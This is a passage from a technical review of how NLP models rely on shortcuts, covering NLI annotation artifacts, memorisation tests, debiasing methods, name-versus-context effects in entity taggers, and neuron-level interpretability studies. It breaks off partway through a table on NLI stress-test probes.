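The models that answer directly all keep 36% to 72% of their advantage on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had to fool a model and so had less use for obvious cues. Size makes little difference, judging by the two OLMo models. Shuffling the words leaves the open models with 32% to 52% of their advantage on MultiNLI and at most 27% on any round of ANLI.

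Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasons before answering, is the exception. It keeps almost as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. This result comes from the first 400 items of each task, so it is too early to say that reasoning models in general avoid the pattern.

### Shortcuts or memory?

MultiNLI has been online since 2017, so a language model might recognise a damaged pair because it saw the original during pretraining. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in several ways.

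In one test, Qwen3.8-27B had to restore a single hidden word in each item. When any word could be hidden, it succeeded on 43% to 70% of items in the sentence-pair tasks, but mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word occurred nowhere else in the item, it succeeded on 29% of items in MultiNLI and between 27% and 34% in the three rounds of ANLI. If the model had been more familiar with MultiNLI than with ANLI, it would have restored a larger share of the hidden words in MultiNLI.

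For the OLMo models, they could search pretraining data directly, using the public collection behind the previous version, OLMo 2. They found exact 13-word matches for over 70% of the premises in the first two rounds of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia, but for only 21% of those in MultiNLI. Long hypotheses from either benchmark hardly ever had a match. If exposure to the text protected a model, ANLI should have been the more robust benchmark.

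They also compared pairs whose premises were in this collection with pairs whose premises were not. Of 80 comparisons across models, datasets and types of damage, seven showed a statistically reliable difference, when about four would be expected to by chance. The differences went in both directions. This is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule it out for every model, because the search would have missed paraphrased copies and the other models' training data are not public.

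If models rely on shortcuts, damaging the input should lower accuracy less on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right than on other pairs, unless the damage removes the cues themselves. The MultiNLI results for Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models matched this prediction. For OLMo 3 32B, removing the nouns lowered accuracy on these easy pairs by 7.5 points less than on the hard ones, and removing the premise lowered it by 18.1 points less. When only nouns and verbs remained, the difference reversed, and accuracy fell 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy pairs across the three models. This was the only type of damage that removed function words, including "not", "no" and "never".

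The hosted models, which run on their providers' servers, did not show this on MultiNLI. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs when the nouns were missing, the opposite of the prediction, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the predicted effect only when the premise was missing. These models may use cues that a word-counting classifier cannot detect, such as overlap between the sentences, or they may have memorised part of MultiNLI.

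### A test on sentences no model has seen

To rule out memorization of the test sentences, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two language models outside the comparison write hypotheses in two styles. For the MultiNLI style, the models followed the original annotation instructions and were given real examples. For the cue-free style, the instructions prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the volunteers' labels matched it.

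This left 368 pairs: 168 in MultiNLI style, 148 without cues, and 52 made by matching sentences from old and new versions of Wikipedia articles. As planned, a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored higher on the MultiNLI-style pairs (65.5%) than on those without cues (41.9%).

| Model | R without nouns: MultiNLI style | R without nouns: cue-free | R with only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI style | R with only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
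|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

Without the nouns, all eight models keep more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. Without the function words, all seven models tested keep more of it on the cue-free pairs. Memorization cannot explain either result. The hosted models and Grok 4.7 also show the easy-pair effect here, though they did not on MultiNLI, so they can use such cues.

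The reversal is the most persuasive part. If the MultiNLI-style pairs were just easier, they should hold up better under both kinds of damage. Still, the cue-free hypotheses are longer, most pairs had only one annotator, and none of the annotators was a native English speaker. The difference without nouns is also small for some models, at four points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models keep 37% to 57% on the cue-free pairs, compared with 14% to 29% on ANLI, so the familiar cues seem to account for only part of the difference between MultiNLI and ANLI. Other cues may remain, or the surviving words may be enough for a real inference when the original pair is easy.

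Models can also score well by using background knowledge. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis studied yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies passages of evidence with each question. They found no useful cues in the wording of the questions. Without the evidence, five language models still kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing, most likely because they had already learned the answers.

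With nothing removed, the eight models scored 93% to 98% on the cue-free pairs, so they can evidently draw these inferences without a familiar cue. The shortcuts in MultiNLI mean that its scores cannot distinguish a model that infers from one that uses cues, but they are not evidence that the models are unable to infer. Interpretability experiments on MultiNLI have the same weakness. The mechanism they find may be a detector for words like "nobody", which some neurons do respond to. It is safer to use pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, or new pairs written without cues.

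### Repairing the data or the training

Better datasets can discourage shortcuts. ANLI reduced the cues without removing them. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on ANLI hypotheses alone, and it still scored 51.0% on the first round and about 42% on the other two. With the premises, it scored 71.3% on the first round but only about 43% on the others, which were so difficult that the premises hardly helped. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, used filtering to make word overlap less useful as a cue. A rule that guesses the label from overlap alone had an F1 of 57% on the unfiltered pairs and 40% on the hard set that remained.

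Product-of-experts training changes what the model learns without changing the data. In the usual version, a deliberately limited "bias model" receives only the cues. During training, the main model's probability for each label is multiplied by the bias model's, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the correct label is contradiction and the hypothesis contains "nobody". The bias model gives contradiction 0.9 and the other labels 0.05 each, while the main model gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The combined probability of contradiction is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.015 + 0.015), or about 0.92. Because the combined prediction is already nearly right, training puts little pressure on the main model to learn the cue. When the bias model gives all three labels equal probability, the combined prediction depends entirely on the main model. After training, the researchers discard the bias model.

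Ravuru and Srivastava tried this with a bias model whose only input is which of their verified cues are present. BERT's score on HANS rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, with a standard deviation of about four points over three training runs, while its MultiNLI score fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's HANS score rose from 74.5% to 78.0%. BERT remained below chance on all three rounds of ANLI, so the training did not make it good at inference in general. A harsher method, which erases the cues' directions from BERT's vectors, lowered its MultiNLI score by about 15 points. Those directions may also carry information that is necessary for the task.

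Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports a smaller drop in accuracy on SNLI, from 89.3% to 89.1%. The method gives a training example less weight the more confident a hypothesis-only model is about it, rather than multiplying probabilities as the title suggests. An example with half the confidence gets about 2.8 times the weight. On 150 test pairs with negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs.

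The trained model also agreed with the hypothesis-only model less often, on 45.0% of pairs instead of 49.9%. This drop is hard to judge because even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter was right, and Mathew gives the hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another.

Training away one shortcut can also make some answers worse. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves this for a simplified linear model in which the real evidence and the shortcuts each add their weight to the decision. For example, the premise might be "The man is awake and the dog is sleeping" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". If word overlap favours entailment with a weight of 2, while the word "sleeping" and the actual meaning favour contradiction with weights of 1.5 and 1, the model correctly answers "contradiction", by 2.5 to 2. If training then removes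 only the model's reliance on "sleeping", overlap wins by 2 to 1 and the model wrongly answers "entailment". In this model, accuracy on the worst-affected group of examples never falls as training removes more shortcuts, but accuracy on other groups can fall.

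## Do entity taggers recognise the name or read the context?

Hypothesis-only classifiers have a counterpart in NER, where researchers hide either the names or the words around them.

The name and its context usually point to the same tag. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, give the example "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". Nicholas is a common first name, "-ov" is a common ending for Slavic surnames, and only a person can abdicate, so a correct tag doesn't show which evidence the tagger used. In "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", the evidence conflicts. The name suggests a former US president but the sentence is about a Japanese city, so a tagger that labels "Obama" a person has relied on the name.

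### Taggers that see only the name or only the context

Agarwal and colleagues compared a full BiLSTM-CRF tagger with versions that lacked part of the input:

- The lookup table gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data and treats every other word as no name.
- The word-only classifier sees one GloVe vector at a time. GloVe vectors come from a large body of web text and are similar for words used in similar ways, so a classifier that has learned "France" can also recognise "Belgium".
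- The context-only tagger reads the sentence from both ends but skips the word it has to tag.

They also fine-tuned one BERT on whole sentences and another on single words. For the context-only test, they gave the whole-sentence BERT sentences in which the word being tagged was replaced with a meaningless placeholder. The F1 scores below are calculated over single words, not whole mentions. The Wikipedia column uses the taggers trained on CoNLL-2003, while MUC-6, an older news collection, has its own training data.

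| Model | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF, full | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| Lookup table | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| GloVe, word only | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| BERT, full | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

Taggers score higher with the word alone than with the context alone on all three datasets, and even the lookup table beats the context-only BiLSTM-CRF. On CoNLL-2003 this is partly because 65% of the entity words in the test data also occur in the training data, compared with 42% for Wikipedia. BERT scores 29 points higher with the word alone than with the context alone on CoNLL-2003, but only 6 points higher on Wikipedia and 3 on MUC-6. The useful contexts also differ between datasets. In MUC-6, 35% of person names follow a title such as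 "Mr", compared with under 3% in the CoNLL test data. Nearly a third of the CoNLL organisations appear in sports results like "France 0 Italy 1", a pattern that doesn't help with Wikipedia.

These scores don't show how much of the full tagger's performance comes from the word and how much from its context, because many words are easy to tag from either. The BERT comparison also favours the word-only version, which was trained for its task, while the context-only version was given the placeholder for the first time in the test. On the other hand, the researchers hid only one word at a time, so when "Mark" was hidden, the model's input still included "Watney" next to it.

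To see how a tagger uses a word and its context together, Agarwal and colleagues built one that multiplies the vectors for each by separate learned weights, called gates, before combining them. For words in names, the context gate averaged 0.906 whether the tag was right or wrong. The word gate averaged 0.831 for correct tags and 0.651 for wrong ones. They took this as a sign that taggers rely too much on the word. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because the word gate may be low when a name is unfamiliar, and such a name would be hard to tag anyway.

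### What people can tell from the context

A low context-only score could mean that the tagger is bad at using context, or that the context doesn't contain the answer. For example, if you hide the name in "James won the league", the winner could be a person or a team. To find out which explanation was right, Agarwal and colleagues took 200 words that the context-only BiLSTM-CRF had tagged wrongly, hid each word in its sentence, and asked three people whether it was a person, organisation, location, miscellaneous name or not a name. They used the most common answer for each word.

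Given only the context, people got 47 of the 200 right (23.5%). A majority chose the same wrong answer on 55.5%, and no answer won a majority on 21%. In a small sample of sentences that the tagger had got right, people got 17 of 20 right. Most of the tagger's errors therefore seem to come from sentences whose context doesn't determine the entity type, rather than from overlooking clues that any reader can find. Given only the word, people got 132 of the same 200 right, but this comparison favours the word because the researchers had picked cases where the tagger had already failed using context.

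BERT's results complicate this explanation. With the word hidden, BERT was right on about two-thirds of the cases that people solved and about half of those they did not. For example, people reached no majority on the missing word in "was put to death in ___'s electric chair Friday", but BERT correctly chose "location" (the word is "Florida"). Agarwal and colleagues suspect that BERT had learned from similar contexts in its training data. A model that has learned a particular newswire's usual phrasing may therefore be able to use contexts that don't help an ordinary reader.

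BERT and the BiLSTM-CRF also fail on different words. Always choosing the correct context-only answer when either model gave one would raise the F1 on CoNLL-2003 to 83.7, far above either model's score. No real system can choose that well, and two guesses are more likely than one to include the right answer by chance, but the context probably contains more information than either model extracts. Agarwal and colleagues say that current systems mostly learn word types.

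### Comparing taggers bucket by bucket

Hiding part of the input is one way to separate names from context. Another is to leave the input alone and check which mentions a tagger gets wrong. Fu, Liu and Neubig (2020), in *Interpretable Multi-dataset Evaluation for Named Entity Recognition*, do this in three steps:

1. They compute an attribute, such as length in words, for every mention in the test data.
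2. They sort the mentions into buckets by its value.
3. They calculate F1 for each bucket and compare taggers within it.

Their eight attributes include the lengths of the mention and its sentence, how densely the sentence is packed with names, and how often the mention occurs in the training data. The most informative for the present question is label consistency:

consistency = (times the training data give this name the correct type) / (times the name occurs in the training data).

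Label consistency is the share of a mention's occurrences in the training data that have the same label as the test mention. If "Chelsea" appears there six times as a person and four times as an organisation, a test mention of the person has a consistency of 0.6 and one of the football club has 0.4. Across twelve taggers and six datasets, label consistency and mention length affected performance in every case. The frequency of a mention's words had a less reliable effect, because seeing a word often helps little if its type keeps changing.

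A companion paper, *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), reports CoNLL-2003 results for the two taggers compared below. Both are LSTM-CRFs with GloVe vectors, and one also has vectors from Flair, a language model that processes text character by character.

| How the training data tag the name | GloVe | Flair + GloVe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| always with the correct type | 98.4 | 98.6 | 0.1 |
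| with the correct type more than half the time | 96.3 | 96.4 | 0.1 |
| with the correct type half the time or less | 81.3 | 87.1 | 5.7 |
| only with other types | 57.8 | 73.6 | 15.8 |
| the name does not occur | 87.2 | 93.4 | 6.2 |
| all mentions | 89.1 | 93.0 | 3.9 |

Flair raises the tagger's overall score by about four points, but the bucket scores show almost no difference for names with a familiar type and a large difference for the rest. Both taggers do worse on names they have seen only with another type than on names they have never seen. This would be expected if they had learned each name's usual type and often predicted it despite the context. Some of the low scores reflect wrong labels. The researchers used the same measure to find annotation errors, and after they corrected 65 test sentences and 14 training sentences, the Flair tagger's score rose from 93.0 to 93.8.

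A name missing from the tagger's training data may still have appeared in the text used to pretrain its vectors, so the score of 93.4 on unseen names doesn't measure only how well the tagger uses context. On tweets, where names are more unusual, the same kind of tagger scored 90.5 on names it had always seen with the correct type and 48.4 on names it had not seen.

More context helps where names are ambiguous. When Fu, Liu and Neubig gave a BERT tagger several neighbouring sentences instead of one, its F1 on the web text in OntoNotes rose from 66.4 to 76.4. Across the datasets, mentions with low consistency gained most.

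Sorting names into buckets by length can also reverse the ranking of two models. *Do LLMs Surpass Encoders for Biomedical NER?* (Obeidat, Al Nahian and Kavuluru, 2025) compared fine-tuned language models with BiomedBERT, an encoder pretrained on medical abstracts. On a dataset of chemicals and diseases, Mistral 7B scored 90.7 overall to BiomedBERT's 88.4, but on names of three or more words it scored 81.7 to BiomedBERT's 84.7. On another dataset, BiomedBERT was slightly ahead overall, but Mistral led by more than four points on the long names.

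### Swapping the names

If a tagger read the context, it should cope when an unfamiliar name replaces a familiar one. Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, replaced every person's name in the CoNLL test data with a name typical of a particular country and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. They repeated this with 20 names per country and averaged the results. These are BERT's scores on person names, again counted by word:

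| Names in the test data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| United States, common | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| India | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Ethiopia | 98.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| Indonesia | 97.8 | 85.8 | 92.0 |
| Vietnam | 98.0 | 84.2 | 89.8 |

Precision hardly changes, so the tagger's errors come mainly from missing unfamiliar names. It does even better on common American names than on the originals. A BiLSTM-CRF that took whole words as input, without their spelling, varied much more from name to name. Its F1 was 98.4 when everybody was called Chris Collins and 37.8 when the name was Trinity Washington.

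The researchers also replaced the names of locations and organisations, and the same tagger then made mistakes that the context should have prevented. For instance, it labelled the Vietnamese newspaper Tien Phong a person, although the sentence introduces it with the word "newspaper". But that sentence also calls the newspaper Italian, so the swap made the sentence slightly odd.

In *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) used real sentences rather than artificial ones. They searched Wikipedia for ambiguous one-word names, such as Obama, and kept 5,275 sentences that an older tagger confidently got wrong but a simple context-only model got right. A control set uses the same names in easy sentences, such as one about Obama the president.

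Taggers trained on CoNLL-2003 all scored 98 or more on the control set. On sentences where name and context conflict, three LSTM-based taggers scored between 28 and 38, and fine-tuned BERT scored about 75. These sentences are unusually misleading because of how they were selected, so the scores measure how taggers resolve such conflicts, not how often the conflicts occur.

BERT's advantage probably comes from learning to predict hidden words in pretraining. When Ghaddar and colleagues fine-tuned it from mostly random weights instead, its performance fell to that of the LSTM taggers.

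They then made names less reliable during training by adding noise to some names' vectors and hiding others completely, and froze the lower half of the network to preserve what it had learned in pretraining. BERT's score on the conflicting sentences rose from 75.6 to 89.7, while its score on the ordinary CoNLL test data stayed at 92.8. A tagger can therefore become much better at using context without scoring higher on the standard benchmark. The overlap between training and test names may even discourage taggers from using context. *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (2020) found that high overlap leads taggers to memorise frequent names and learn fewer context patterns that would help with new ones.

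### Large language models

Large language models are trained on text containing far more names than any NER training set, which could improve their recognition of names without improving their use of context. Zhan and colleagues found signs of this in the CoNLL-2003 errors of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a BERT-based tagger. Missed names made up 45.5% of the BERT tagger's errors and 13.7% of Llama's, while names given the wrong type made up 29.0% of the BERT tagger's errors and 38.2% of Llama's. In "Permian cash prices", Llama tagged "Permian" as a location where the annotators had chosen "miscellaneous", probably because it associates the word with a region.

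The same researchers tested for memorisation by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as A for organisations and B for persons, before fine-tuning eight language models. Average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points, and they concluded that the models do not rely on memorised pairs of names and labels. But the test left the names unchanged, so the models could still have relied heavily on them. A model that has already learned that Albright is a surname only has to learn that B means "person".

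In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) varied the names themselves. They collected about 12,000 real but mostly rare names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, such as the surname Adomite, which resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into two-sentence texts that would suit either a person or a thing, then asked twelve language models to find personal information in them. The table gives the share of names that some of these models, and an older Flair tagger, recognised as names of people.

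| Model | Common US first names | Ambiguous names | Mineral-like names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Flair tagger | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The models often classified names by what they resembled. Context had some influence, since Gemini 2.5 Flash classified at least 10% of the names in each ambiguous group differently in different texts. As in the earlier human test, the texts often didn't make clear what kind of thing a name referred to. In a survey, people recognised only 66% of a selection of difficult names as persons, and they mistook 40% of the real places, minerals and other things for persons. The experiment therefore shows that resemblance misleads models, but it doesn't show that they ignore a clear context.

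Their errors are also easy to reduce. When Pham and colleagues added a warning about unusual names and one worked example to the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 0.78 to 0.95, although the example closely resembled the test items. The newer Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash scored 0.92 to 0.93 without either addition.

Two studies of related tasks found that performance drops when names are less familiar. In *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (2024), where the task is to choose a very specific type for a given name, most methods did worse on rarer names, and the effect persisted in Qwen3 models of every size tested. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in documents with fictitious ones and asked questions whose answers did not change. OLMo 3 7B Instruct's score fell from 58.3% to 54.5%, a small but statistically reliable drop.

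Unfamiliar or misleading names still cause errors in language models, though fewer in the newest ones tested, so the older finding holds in part. None of these experiments measures how well a language model tags from the name alone or the context alone, as Agarwal and colleagues did for BERT, so they don't show which contributes more. This matters for finding where a model represents entity types, because on ordinary news text a probe for "location" may detect little more than familiar place names. Sentences like the one about Obama in Fukui are a better test because the familiar name suggests the wrong type.

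## What do neurons in these models respond to?

Hiding words and swapping names can show which parts of the input a model depends on, but not what the model does with them. To study the model's internals, a researcher can collect the inputs that activate a single neuron and look for what they have in common. With a probe, the researcher instead chooses a property first and then looks for it in the activations.

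### Describing a neuron with a formula

A person could read through a neuron's inputs and guess the pattern, but this is slow, and two people may see different patterns. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated the guessing. They trained a recurrent NLI model on SNLI. The model encodes the premise and hypothesis separately, combines the two vectors, and passes the result through two layers of 1,024 neurons before choosing a label. They studied the second layer.

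Each of their descriptions is a logical formula over yes/no features of a sentence pair:

- whether the premise, or the hypothesis, contains a given word (one of the 2,000 most common);
- whether the premise, or the hypothesis, contains a given part of speech, such as an adverb;
- whether the two sentences share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words.

AND, OR and NOT combine the features. Another operator, NEIGHBORS, stands for any of the five words whose GloVe vectors are closest to a given word's.

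To score a formula, Mu and Andreas ran the model on 10,000 SNLI pairs and compared the pairs that activated the neuron at all with the pairs for which the formula was true:

overlap = (pairs where both hold) / (pairs where at least one holds).

Suppose a neuron is active on 600 pairs. The word "sleeping" appears in the hypothesis of 200 pairs, and the neuron is active on 180 of them. The formula "the hypothesis contains 'sleeping'" then scores 180 / (600 + 200 − 180), or 0.29. If another 300 hypotheses contain "sitting" and 240 of them activate the neuron, adding "OR the hypothesis contains 'sitting'" raises the score to 420 / (600 + 500 − 420), or 0.62.

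With more than 4,000 features, there are too many formulas to score them all, so the researchers used a beam search:

1. Score every single feature and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of these with every other feature and keep the ten best results.
3. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

A beam search can miss the best formula if its parts score badly on their own. The algorithm in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) avoids this by calculating the highest score that any extension of a partial formula could reach. It drops a partial formula only when another is certain to do better. This finds the best formula for the given features, but that formula will still describe the neuron poorly if those features don't include the one that matters.

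These are some of the five-part formulas that Mu and Andreas found for the NLI model:

| Neuron | Formula, in words | Overlap | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | The hypothesis contains "nobody", and the premise has no adverb, no "hair" and no "'s". | 0.47 | towards contradiction |
| 15 | The hypothesis contains "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits", and the premise does not contain "sits". | 0.24 | towards contradiction |
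| 870 | The premise contains "man" but not "woman", and the hypothesis does not contain "man"; or the hypothesis contains "eating" or "dancing" (with some exceptions). | 0.12 | towards contradiction |
| 99 | The sentences share over 75% of their words, the hypothesis has no adjective and the premise no "people"; or the premise contains "basket" or "tv". | 0.12 | towards entailment |
| 473 | The premise contains a noun, and the hypothesis has no "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". | 0.59 | away from contradiction |

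The first four resemble shortcuts that other researchers had found in the data. "Nobody" and "sleeping" are annotation artifacts, and neuron 99 responds to the word overlap that HANS tests. The model therefore had individual neurons that roughly tracked these cues.

The formula describes the neuron only roughly. An overlap of 0.12 means that both apply to only 12% of the pairs where either applies. For example, neuron 870 responds strongly to a premise about a guy pointing at a giant blackberry and a hypothesis about a woman tearing down a display, but the formula is false for this pair because the premise contains "guy" instead of "man". The neuron may respond to a change from male to female, which the formula captures only for the most common word. Overlap scores kept rising even when Mu and Andreas allowed formulas of more than 30 parts, so short formulas leave out a lot.

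Longer formulas also make the neurons look more specialised. Only 39% of single-feature descriptions belonged to just one neuron, compared with 96% of five-part formulas. But longer formulas would differ more often even if the neurons behaved much alike.

### Does a model do better when its neurons are easy to describe?

Mu and Andreas applied the same method to ResNet-18, an image network that classifies scenes, using labelled objects, parts of objects and colours as features. For each neuron in both models, they measured the model's accuracy on the inputs that activated the neuron and compared that accuracy with the overlap score of the neuron's formula.

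Accuracy was higher for neurons with better-fitting formulas in the image network (r = 0.31), but lower for such neurons in the NLI model (r = −0.60). The researchers attribute the difference to the features. Recognising a sink and a bathtub is a sensible way to recognise a bathroom, but no short formula about which words occur can decide whether one sentence follows from another. If such a formula describes an NLI neuron well, the neuron is probably tracking a shortcut. If a neuron computed a real relation between the sentences, no formula would fit it well, because the listed features can't express that relation.

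Differences in how often neurons are active could also produce part of the negative correlation. Neuron 473 has the highest overlap in the table, yet Mu and Andreas call its function unclear. Its formula is true of most SNLI pairs, since nearly every caption contains a noun and few hypotheses contain the three excluded words. A neuron that is active on most pairs will match such a formula well without being specialised, and the model's accuracy on those pairs will be close to its overall accuracy. Neurons that are active less often may respond to pairs the model usually classifies correctly. Comparing only neurons that are active equally often would show how much of the correlation remains.

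### Inputs built from the formulas

If a formula describes a neuron correctly, it should predict how the model will react to new sentences. Mu and Andreas edited SNLI pairs by hand so that the correct label became neutral but a neuron with a known formula would push the model towards another answer.

| Neuron and its cue | Premise | Hypothesis | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39: "nobody" | Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen. | **Nobody but** the ladies are cooking. | contradiction |
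| 133: words related to "couch" | 5 women sit around a table doing some crafts. | 5 women sit around a table **near a couch**. | contradiction |
| 941: "inside", "indoors" | Two people are sitting in a **pool**. | A couple of people are inside and not standing. | entailment |

The bold words are the edits. In the first two pairs, the original label was entailment, and the model had predicted it correctly. In the last pair, the edit replaced "station" with "pool" in the premise, and the model's prediction stayed the same although a pool can be outdoors.

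These edits show that the formulas can help a person find the model's mistakes. But they are a few chosen examples, with no count of how often such edits fail. They also change the input rather than the neuron. The word "nobody" probably affects many neurons, so the first example doesn't show that neuron 39 caused the mistake. To test that, a researcher could keep the edited sentence, set neuron 39 to zero and check whether the model stops answering "contradiction". Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as proof of cause.

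### Which neurons matter for which entity label

In *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, a study of an entity tagger, Xin, Lin and Yu (2019) made the kind of intervention that is missing here. They trained a deliberately small tagger on CoNLL-2003, with one left-to-right LSTM with 50 neurons and an output layer that multiplies each neuron's activation by a separate weight for each tag. The tagger's F1 was 86.4, compared with 89.5 for a standard BiLSTM-CRF from the same toolkit.

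They defined the sensitivity of neuron i to tag j as

s(i, j) = average of w(i, j) × h(i) over words that the model tags j − the same average over all other words,

where h(i) is the neuron's activation and w(i, j) its output weight for the tag. If a neuron adds 1.2 on average to the score for B-LOC at words that receive this tag, and 0.1 at other words, its sensitivity to B-LOC is 1.1.

Some neurons were sensitive mainly to specific tags. Neuron 10 had a sensitivity of 1.05 to B-MISC and no more than 0.18 to any other tag. Neuron 17 was sensitive to both B-LOC (1.17) and I-MISC (1.29), while neuron 7 was not sensitive to any tag in particular. Every tag had several sensitive neurons.

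Xin and colleagues then set neurons to zero one after another, starting with those most sensitive to a chosen tag. Accuracy on that tag fell much faster than on other tags. Neuron 38 ranks among the top ten for both B-LOC and I-ORG, and removing it lowered accuracy on both. The tagger's overall accuracy hardly changed, probably in part because most words in a news story are not names.

Xin and colleagues also trained three more taggers from different random starting points. The specialist neurons differed between taggers, but some patterns recurred. Neurons sensitive to the beginning tag for a type of name tended to be sensitive to its inside tag as well, and neurons sensitive to O, the tag for words outside names, tended to have low sensitivity to the inside tags. Xin and colleagues speculate that the neurons represent the rough type of the word and whether a name has already begun. Their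 measure can't confirm this, because it shows which tag a neuron supports, not what the neuron detects. A neuron that supports B-PER might respond to titles, first names or the start of a sentence.

### From single neurons to pathways

If several neurons share the work of recognising a location, then describing them one at a time may hide what they do together. Fiacco and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that are active together, which they call pathways, and used the same procedure on both tasks:

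1. Run the model on many examples and record the activations in a matrix, with one row for each example and one column for each neuron.
2. Apply principal component analysis. This finds the weighted combination of neurons that varies most across the examples, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each combination is a pathway, and a neuron's weight in it is called its loading.
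3. Train a probe for each known property, such as "this word has a capital letter", and record the weight that the probe gives each neuron.
4. Rank the neurons by their loadings in a pathway and again by their weights in a probe, and compare the two rankings.

For the last step they used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of neurons and d the difference between a neuron's two ranks. Suppose four neurons have loadings of 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and probe weights of 2.0, 2.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Only the top two change places, so Σ d² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A high value would suggest that the model has a group of neurons doing something like the probe's job.

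For each model they kept enough pathways to account for about 75% of the variance, a threshold that they say they chose arbitrarily.

| Model | Pathways | Variance covered | F1 of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention, MultiNLI | 15 | 76.9% | 72.8 |
| Recurrent encoder, MultiNLI | 175 | 76.5% | 57.4 |
| Tagger with convolutional spelling network | 40 | 74.5% | 94.4 |
| Tagger with LSTM spelling network | 35 | 75.1% | 83.7 |

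Fiacco and colleagues interpret the gap between 15 and 175 as a sign that the decomposable attention model is more internally coherent. Its pathways also correlated somewhat more strongly with the label. Three had correlations above 0.25, while none in the recurrent encoder exceeded 0.2.

Sentence length may explain the small number of pathways. The decomposable attention model adds up one comparison vector for every word, so longer sentences tend to produce larger sums. A few components could cover much of the variance just by tracking sentence length. The number of pathways is also a poor guide to quality in the taggers, where the much better model needs slightly more of them.

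The clearest pathway is in the tagger with the convolutional network. It combines neurons from the part that processes a word's letters with neurons from the part that processes the sentence, and it is typically active for capitalised words. It is also active for "van" and "de", which are lowercase parts of some surnames. Fiacco and colleagues conclude that the tagger memorised these exceptions, and they found no such pathway in the other tagger. But most capitalised words in this data are names, so the pathway might instead track whether a word is part of a name. Sentences about a white van would help to separate these explanations, because the pathway should also be active there if the tagger memorised the word.

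### What the NLI probes could have detected

The known properties for the two entailment models came from the NLI stress tests, a 2018 collection of sentence pairs in several categories, such as negation and numerical reasoning. Fiacco and colleagues mixed the categories and trained probes to predict each pair's category from a model's activations. They took a successful probe as a sign that the model encodes the type of reasoning the pair requires.

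The way the pairs were made gives reason for doubt. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) describes three of the categories as ordinary MultiNLI pairs with a fixed phrase added. For example, one negation item has the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" and the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". The added phrase does not change the logical relation between the premise and the hypothesis.

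| Category | What marks its items | Probe F1, decomposable attention | Probe F1, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | 1.00 | 0.93 |
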